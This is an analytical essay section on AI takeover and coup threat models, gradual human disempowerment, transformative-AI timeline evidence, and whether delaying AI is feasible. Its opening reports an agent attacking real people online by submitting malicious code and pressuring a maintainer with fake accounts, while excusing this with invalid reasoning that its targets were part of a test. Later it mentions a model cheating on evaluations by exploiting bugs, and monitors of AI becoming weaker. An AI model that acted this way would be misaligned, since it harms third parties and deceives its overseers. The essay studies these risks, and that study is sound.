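Evidence from 2026 bears mainly on the early steps of this route. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. In July, it ran a cybersecurity test of *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, which AISI (2026) investigated further, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a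 software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

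This is good evidence that advanced AI systems sometimes ignore the limits people set and that their stated reasons can be unreliable, but it is much weaker evidence about takeover. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, and the published findings don't show any of them pursuing lasting power.

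People may also become less able to notice a more serious attempt in time. Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, though that doesn't mean monitoring has failed. Developers need monitoring to work because they can't yet guarantee how their systems will behave.

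Thorstad doubts that AI systems would want power enough to disempower humanity for it. Even if they did, their goals might drift. If humans fail to align AI, those AI systems might also fail to align their successors, and then no particular goals would be locked in. This is a fair objection to the idea that AI systems with one strange goal would rule the galaxy for a trillion years. But a change in the rulers' goals wouldn't put people back in charge. A long series of AI regimes could each want something different and still keep the resources it needed. Drift would help people only if it happened to produce rulers who wanted to return power to them, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

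The objection does make it harder to say how bad the result would be, since that depends on what kind of civilisation the AI systems built. MacAskill suspects that most readers will think that civilisation worse than ours.

### Seizure of power by a small group

Would-be dictators have always needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can stall and workers can strike. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the government and army later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents and design new weapons.

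After the coup, automated police and soldiers would keep the group in power while AI-driven growth strengthened it against other countries. The group could then make its rule last by the methods described above. MacAskill imagines Stalin training AI copies of himself to fill the Politburo, the police and the army. He also fears that a world dictator would be more likely than most people to be sadistic or narcissistic, and would never have to listen to an opposing argument. A world authority strong enough to enforce a long ban on AI might create a similar danger.

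People could use AI to seize power only if it did what they wanted. Progress on alignment would therefore make AI itself less likely to take over, but it could make it easier for people to take over using AI, unless there were also controls on whom the systems obeyed.

One objection is that rival countries, some of them with nuclear weapons, would check any group that seized Washington or Beijing. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead anyway. He thinks AI could speed up its own development so much that capabilities grow faster than exponentially, in which case even a small lead could soon become decisive. This is the less convincing part of his reply. The explosive growth might not happen, and nuclear weapons can deter an attacker with a far larger economy, so the leading power would also need a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons.

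His better answer doesn't require anyone to win. New technology might make territory much easier to defend than to conquer. Castles and trenches once gave defenders this advantage, until attackers found ways around them, but after technological maturity there would be no new ways to find. Countries could also sign treaties and have AI systems enforce them, if each side could verify what the other's systems were built to do. In either case, rivals would keep one another out, and each regime could become permanent within its own borders. Its AI officials would keep supporting it even if foreigners were happier, unlike the Soviet officials who lost faith when they saw this.

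Rival powers might therefore prevent a permanent world dictatorship, but a fifth of humanity could still end up under a permanent dictatorship. The loss would be smaller, though how much smaller would depend partly on who settled space. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill thinks the race to claim them could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to accelerate technology, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way would probably take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

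### Gradual loss of human influence

The third route does not require anyone to seize power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people to function. The importance of this dependence is easy to underestimate because no known society has been without it.

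In the United States, consumers account for around 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Businesses make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people have money because employers need their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, firms that keep human workers will tend to lose to firms that replace them. Wages would then shrink as a share of the economy, and ordinary buyers would have less influence over what businesses make.

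Governments have needed their citizens too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues see this need as a major reason states came to educate people and give them political rights. States funded by oil need their citizens less, so they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Its automated police could also stop protests before they began.

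Ideas have also depended on people, because a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss most of what people read could keep such a belief going.

People might live comfortably, richer than today, but have little say in where the economy goes. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural side of this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways flourishing even though they have little influence over the states they live in. In a harsher version, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. Either condition could be permanent because people would no longer have anything the economy or the state needed that they could withhold to regain their influence.

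If the economy stops serving people, voters can make the state redistribute wealth, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the problem to the state. Citizens who live on government payments have lost their economic power over the state, and they now depend on it for income. Companies can also influence the institutions meant to restrain them, as tobacco companies did for decades by using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes.

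Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the objection more strongly. He criticises scenarios like this one for including feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out feedback that would slow the decline. Societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise, yet in these scenarios people slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. The expectation of very advanced AI could even set off a political upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause a run that ruins it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

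Jedlička is right that smooth decline is only one possibility, and probably not the most likely. But *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider resistance, and much of its argument explains why resistance would weaken. Strikes and mutinies work only while employers need workers and armies need soldiers. Adaptation is therefore most likely to succeed early, but that is also when people have the least reason to insist on it, because the losses are still small and AI is bringing obvious benefits. Jedlička doesn't predict a good outcome either. He expects futures that branch, reverse or change suddenly, and a violent conflict over AI could do lasting damage.

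Some of this could be measured as it happens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and counting the major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. If those numbers rose while people remained as able to change laws and company policies, that would be evidence that institutions were adapting.

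## Whether transformative AI is likely soon

Each of these routes to permanent loss requires AI more capable than today's. Premise 2 is that transformative AI will arrive within about ten years, or by late 2036. Someone who expects it in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2035 both accept the premise, although they would prepare very differently.

Most forecasters predict an event that would come before transformative AI, and much of their disagreement comes from choosing different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an *automated coder* as AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a *superhuman AI researcher* as AI so capable that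 a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers with no AI. AGI might come soon after that and a transformed economy later still, so a forecaster could consistently predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and an industrial revolution in 2035.

### The length of task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of AI progress. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives an AI agent the same tasks and fits a curve to how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take humans longer. The agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, task length here indicates how difficult a task is, not how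 long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

GPT-4, from early 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. METR updated the measure again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

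Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching year-long tasks would then take a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would get there in about 20 months, in the middle of 2028. At the slower rate METR measured for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every seven months, it would take until early 2030.

The faster rate might not last. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that it came from a rapid expansion of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. It also argued that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of all training compute. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

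The horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. When METR revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every assumption tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. At the current rate, an error that large would move the mid-2028 date by only about four months. METR (2026) also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting bugs so often that its horizon depended heavily on how the testers counted those runs.

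A more serious weakness is that METR's main tasks have answers a computer can check, and most work doesn't. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful. Even so, the newest models were "borderline above the bar" at this, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

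Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about real work inside their companies. He uses a stricter standard, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. He estimates that by September the best models could complete METR-style tasks almost 27 hours long at that rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real research tasks, which works out to about 12 minutes.

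Comparing each company's models with its own data gives smaller gaps, 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. If AI improved equally fast at both kinds of work, a 33-fold gap would mean a wait of only about a year and a half. But Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly than the trend. Critics have replied that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would limit any model's success rate. Four months is also a short time over which to estimate a growth rate.

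### How well models predict text

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a network predicts unseen text after *pretraining*, the first stage of its training. Each further drop in loss normally takes several times as much compute as the one before, and the curve of loss against compute should gradually flatten.

OpenAI's loss curve, by contrast, has steepened. In November 2026 the company published the loss of 13 models going back to 2022, measured on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

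This measure doesn't require anyone to invent tasks or time people doing them, but a drop in loss doesn't correspond neatly to a gain in any particular ability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure also leaves out whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning.

OpenAI may just have been catching up. On the forum LessWrong, gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Two broader indexes of AI capability show no such break in their trends, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the discrepancy, METR's researchers hypothesize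 that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research, so data from 2027 should help test that explanation.

### AI's share of AI research

If AI takes over AI research, progress could become much faster than any of these trends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on how far its model Claude has automated the company's AI research. In his extrapolation, Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

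However, the share of a project that AI does differs from how much it speeds the project up. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the project would finish only about 1.33 times as fast. If AI did 90%, it would finish ten times as fast. The last parts to be automated therefore affect the speed most, and they may well be the parts that need judgment.

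METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and staff interviews to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. It found that they had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, based on an index that combines the results of many tests. Other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that AI itself now accounts for about 80% of the speedup.

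Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that such a gain is more impressive than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each normally contributes half, and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. With other reasonable shares, the figure is nearer two and a half.
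2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra compute, the increase in labour must be the square of the increase in methods. Allowing for uncertainty, she takes two to three times as the range for methods, which means four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount.

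Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12-fold, close to that result. But METR (2026) had warned in July that self-reports and counts of lines of code are poor measures of research speed. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist offers a more ordinary explanation for the faster improvement in Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began training them on a large scale to reason step by step. AI agents were then too weak to have caused that. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, so Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain later. METR believes AI caused Anthropic's speed-up, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before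 publication, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

### Growth in compute

Compute is easier to count, because outsiders can observe chip sales and data centre construction. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that growth continued for three years, companies would be buying about 16 times as much computing power each quarter as they do now.

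This supports the other trends, since more compute allows larger models and more experiments. But it doesn't measure what the extra compute will achieve, and in 2023 the same measure was growing about sixfold a year.

### What forecasters expect

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the company that became Google DeepMind, both gave short timelines for AGI in autumn 2026. Hassabis expected AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. He has proposed testing for it by seeing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, a lower standard that roughly means an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Both men have inside knowledge, but they also work for a company that benefits when people believe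 AI will soon become enormously powerful.

The AI Futures Project has less of a commercial interest, and it publishes its changes of mind. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. The group considered that the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75%. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, everyone who wrote the November update thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed things down.

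The forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) depends a good deal on one assessment of one company. The group had previously relied heavily on time horizons, but they concede that nobody knows what horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. Kokotajlo had lowered the 80% time horizon he required from three years to one after a single impressive AI model came out. A simpler forecasting model by METR's Thomas Kwa, described in METR's notes in February 2026, put the near-total automation of AI research at around 2032.

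Some forecasters have been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she thought this guess was much too conservative. The November figure is close to the top of her range.

Large surveys give later dates. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. It's hard to treat either date as a considered estimate. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research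 Institute published results from a standing panel of experts, who gave roughly a one-in-three chance that AI's effects by 2040 would be at least as large as those of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. Of these forecasts, this is the closest to premise 2, though it is much less confident. The experts gave it before the results of 2026.

| Forecast | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
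| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | Within two to three years |
| Kwa, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | Around 2032 |
| Expert panel, November 2025 | Effects at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's | About one in three by 2040 |
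| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

AI systems are unevenly reliable, even on tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the economy, METR expects the horizon for some kinds of work to be several powers of ten longer than for others.

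Small error rates add up in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects a mistake has about a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without error. Agents do catch some of their mistakes, and METR's finding that they can complete increasingly long tasks suggests they are getting better at it. But employers need dependable results on their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

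The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building products with them and from adopting those products, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, however well models do on tests.

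Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so calling AI "normal" doesn't mean they think it is unimportant. In a follow-up later in 2025, they stressed that their view is a way of understanding AI, not a claim that it will stay weak. That November, they and members of the AI Futures Project agreed in a joint essay that a sufficiently strong AGI, if built and deployed in the near future, would not be a normal technology. Their dispute is therefore mainly about whether anyone will build such a system soon. Kapoor said in November 2026 that he wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks.

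The usual reply is that AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt AI. They can use a new model in their own research the day they finish training it, and if this makes AI superhuman at research, it could invent things that spread much faster than electric motors did. This reply works well for superintelligence but less well for transformative AI, which Karnofsky defined by its effects on the world, because even a superhuman researcher would have to wait for drug trials, construction and the law. However, AI could do permanent damage without transforming the whole economy. For example, a small group could use it to seize a country before most firms had worked out how to use it.

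Money and electricity may also run short. Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year. For purchases of computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to rise about 1.8-fold a year, or 18-fold in five years. An industry that started at $500 billion a year would then be spending $9 trillion a year. The largest AI systems of 2028 to 2030 may each need around 2 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, and the next generation would need several times more. Unless AI earns trillions of dollars, growth in compute has to slow around the end of this decade. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expect slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers.

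Progress would continue even if growth slowed. Better methods would keep getting more out of the available chips, and AI that was close to transformative might earn enough to pay for its own expansion. But a slowdown does imply that the chance of transformative AI is unusually high in the next few years. If companies haven't built it by 2031, the annual chance after that may be lower, and the wait could be long.

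These objections weaken the case for 2027 more than they weaken premise 2. The most pessimistic figure above is OpenAI's 12 minutes at 80% reliability on real research tasks. If that horizon doubled only once a year, less than a third as fast as METR's current trend, it would still reach a month of full-time work in a little under ten years. That might not be enough to transform society, and the growth could stop. But for premise 2 to be false, progress on real work would have to be slower than this, or adoption would have to take a long time afterwards. Both are possible. Someone who takes Narayanan and Kapoor seriously could reasonably put premise 2 at 50%, while someone persuaded by METR's findings at Anthropic might say 90%.

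### How a short horizon affects the case for delay

Governments need time to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate with one another. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, an agency that takes five years to set up will come too late. Even a rule that AI companies agree on quickly may give them less time than they expected. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan has responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve too. If the companies set the first limit 0.156 below today's loss, they would reach it in one year at OpenAI's new rate of progress, rather than the seven years it would have taken at the old rate.

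If transformative AI is far off, governments have more time to act but less reason to. Few will make large sacrifices to prevent a danger that might appear in twenty years and that nobody can yet demonstrate. If the danger is two or three years away, ordinary people can see evidence of it. In a filing to investors before its shares went on sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Mowshowitz has backed a call for Congress to subpoena the company to find out more. Neither could have happened when the best models could do only a few minutes of work.

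Short forecasts can also backfire. If advocates of delay base their case on transformative AI arriving in 2027 and it doesn't, they will find it harder to persuade anyone in 2030, when the danger might be greater. A ten-year forecast is a safer basis because it leaves time to build some institutions, and today's politicians would still live with the results.

A forecast that transformative AI will arrive soon does not show that delaying it is impossible. Lifland and colleagues give 2027 as the likely year for a superhuman AI researcher only if nobody makes a substantial effort to slow down. They did not predict what would happen if a government restricted training.

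## What counts as delay, and what it means to call delay infeasible

A government could restrict training to limit how fast the best models improve, to stop frontier work for six months, or to forbid superintelligence until scientists know how to control it. All of these count as delay, but a good reason to think one is infeasible may not apply to the others.

### Kinds of delay

Proposals differ in scope (what they would restrict), trigger (what would start the restriction), length, and exit condition (what would end it). There are four main kinds:

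- *Pacing* slows the most advanced development without stopping it.
- A *pause* stops it for a limited time, after which work resumes.
- A *conditional ban* has no end date but ends when some condition holds, such as good evidence that the next system would be safe.
- A *permanent ban* never ends.

Premise 3 is about indefinite delay, which includes both conditional and permanent bans. A conditional ban could last for centuries, but it could also be short. If researchers met its condition in four years, nobody would have to keep the ban going after that.

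The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter released by the Future of Life Institute. Seven months later, Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* reported that the pause had not happened.

In July 2026, AI company employees made a milder request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) lists Amodei and Pachocki among the signatories.

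A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described ways to do it. One is to make companies spend at least 70% of their compute running existing models for customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Pacing would become a pause if regulators raised the customers' share to 100%, because no company could then train a new frontier model. Another is to bar companies from using a model in their own AI research until nine months after it finished training.

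The group would prefer to cap risk directly, if governments could run such a system well. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the company would have to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below, say, 1% a month. A company that stayed at that limit for three years would have about a 30% chance of causing one. The group admits that the limit is enormously high by the standards of aviation, where the comparable figure is one in a billion per flight hour, but thinks that even 1% might be very hard to achieve.

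The same forecasters had just published a much larger plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which they call a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Companies keep training new models, but only up to a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human minds and set those systems to work on alignment. They go further only when they are very sure it is safe.

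Semafor described this plan as a temporary pause, although for much of the period it is pacing. Even under the plan, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In an online discussion, the AI Futures Project said a harsher alternative, which aims to gain more than 25 years, might be even better.

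Other proposals would stop only one kind of AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes forbidding systems that match or exceed the best humans in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once, partly through hard limits on the compute used to train or run a model. Developers could still build "tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* gives the examples of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars, which act by themselves but can only drive. Tool AI has become harder to distinguish from the forbidden systems since Aguirre made his proposal, because general-purpose models needed close supervision then and can now finish a week's work by themselves.

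In October 2025, a wide range of public figures signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. They included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, according to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a treaty. He sets no condition for ending the ban, and sees no technical solution in sight for controlling such systems. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would end its ban once superintelligence could be developed safely.

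| Proposal | Scope | Trigger | Length or exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None; start at once | At least six months |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Frontier of automated AI development | If slowing down becomes necessary | Not stated |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Capabilities above a rising ceiling | A deal between the United States and China | About 2040, if alignment succeeds |
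| Aguirre, 2025 | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent | None; start at once | Until people have the science and institutions to build it safely |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Superintelligence | None; start at once | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support |
| Miotti, 2026 | Superintelligence | None; start at once | Not stated |

### Stopping, and deciding when to go on

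A ban with an exit condition needs someone to decide when developers have met that condition. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes *red-lighting* (halting further progress) from *green-lighting* (approving further steps once they are safe enough). Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote this in a personal capacity.

Red-lighting is easier to design than green-lighting because inspectors need only check that nobody is training a forbidden system. Green-lighting a system requires someone to examine it and judge it safe. If the judges come from rival countries, they may learn one another's algorithms and other secrets, so governments might refuse to join. The judges would also gain great power over a technology that everyone wants.

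However, the main purpose of halting progress is to give researchers time to work on alignment, and a halt doesn't by itself make the next system safer. Some alignment work requires experiments on capable AI. If a treaty forbade those experiments and then collapsed after ten years, developers might start racing again with faster chips and little more idea of how to control what they built. Carlsmith doubts that a complete halt would last for decades, so he prefers safety standards that apply at each new level of capability and that developers could realistically meet.

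People who think that current alignment research is hopeless, or mostly helps make AI more capable, have less reason to want green-lighting. They would stop everything first and work out how to restart later. Carlsmith accepts that even this could be worthwhile if further progress were dangerous enough.

A conditional ban can also become permanent if its exit condition is never met. The ban in the October 2025 statement would never end if scientists never agreed that superintelligence is safe, or if voters kept opposing it for reasons unrelated to safety. Carlsmith criticises advocates who demand something like a formal proof of safety, because other dangers continue while people wait.

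### What "infeasible" means

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, examine the principle that someone ought to do something only if it is feasible for them. If that principle is right and delaying AI indefinitely is infeasible, no government can have a duty to do so, however dangerous AI may be.

An action can be feasible even if it is unlikely. *Feasibility (2016)* gives the example of an academic dancing like a chicken at work. This may be extremely unlikely, but it is plainly feasible, because the academic would succeed if they tried. Brennan and Southwood therefore define feasibility as a reasonable probability of success if someone tries.

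*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) starts from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about, and distinguishes two kinds of obstacle. *Hard constraints*, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule an outcome out. *Soft constraints*, such as economic incentives, institutions and culture, make success less likely, but people can sometimes change them. An outcome that violates no hard constraint is more or less feasible depending on how probable success is given the soft ones.

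No law of physics forces anyone to build superintelligence, so the obstacles to delay are soft constraints. Calling delay infeasible therefore means that even a serious attempt would probably fail. Whether it would fail depends on who makes the attempt. A company can easily stop its own research, but it can't do much to delay AI worldwide. As Carlsmith points out, a company that wants to slow down to work on safety without falling behind can do so only for as long as its lead lasts. If it is four months ahead, it can gain four months. The American and Chinese governments could gain far more time by acting together.

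*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects that a definition based on trying leaves out whatever stops people from trying. Suppose a president could negotiate a treaty but never will, because doing so would certainly lose them the next election. The treaty is feasible under this definition, but most people would call it politically infeasible.

One solution is to estimate three things separately: the chance that governments make a serious attempt, the chance that the attempt works at first, and the chance that the delay then lasts long enough. With invented figures of 10%, 50% and 40%, the chance of a delay that lasts long enough is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2%. A sceptic who says such a delay has a 2% chance might therefore accept all the same figures as a campaigner who says a serious attempt has a 50% chance of working at first, even though they seem to disagree.

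The pause proposed in 2023 failed because nobody tried it. No government ordered the leading companies to stop, and they didn't stop voluntarily, so the episode is very little evidence of what would have happened if they had stopped. If the United States and China signed a treaty and both secretly trained the systems it banned, that would be a different kind of failure, because governments would have tried to delay AI and failed.

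A delay could also work for a while and then collapse. Astral Codex Ten predicts that a deal between the United States and China would probably fall apart if they did nothing with it for fifty years. Relations might break down, or better chips and algorithms might let people train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns. If a treaty had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 59% chance of lasting five years, a 35% chance of lasting ten, and about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty.

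These failures call for different remedies. Winning an election could put a president who wants a treaty in office, but detecting cheating would take better inspections. But the failures are connected, because governments that expect a treaty to fail are less likely to propose one. Kokotajlo concedes that governments may not try. He told Axios in *First look* that he thinks it is still worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

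### The case that delay is infeasible

People who think that indefinite delay is infeasible usually rely on one or more of these premises:

1. Rivals will not stop.
2. Nobody can reliably detect cheating.
3. People do not hold back valuable technologies.
4. Governments and voters will not pay the cost.

The argument doesn't need all four. A treaty fails if rivals won't stop, even if inspectors could detect every violation. It may also fail if nobody can detect cheating, even if every government signed in good faith.

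The premises are stronger against some kinds of delay than others. The AI Futures Project estimates that a country which hid a small share of its chips would need more than a decade to build a superintelligence that gave it a decisive advantage. If so, undetected cheating could undermine a fifty-year ban but not a five-year pause. Voters who would never give up AI altogether might accept a rule that delays new models by a year. The four premises are most persuasive against indefinite delay, which is the only kind that premise 3 of the main argument rules out.

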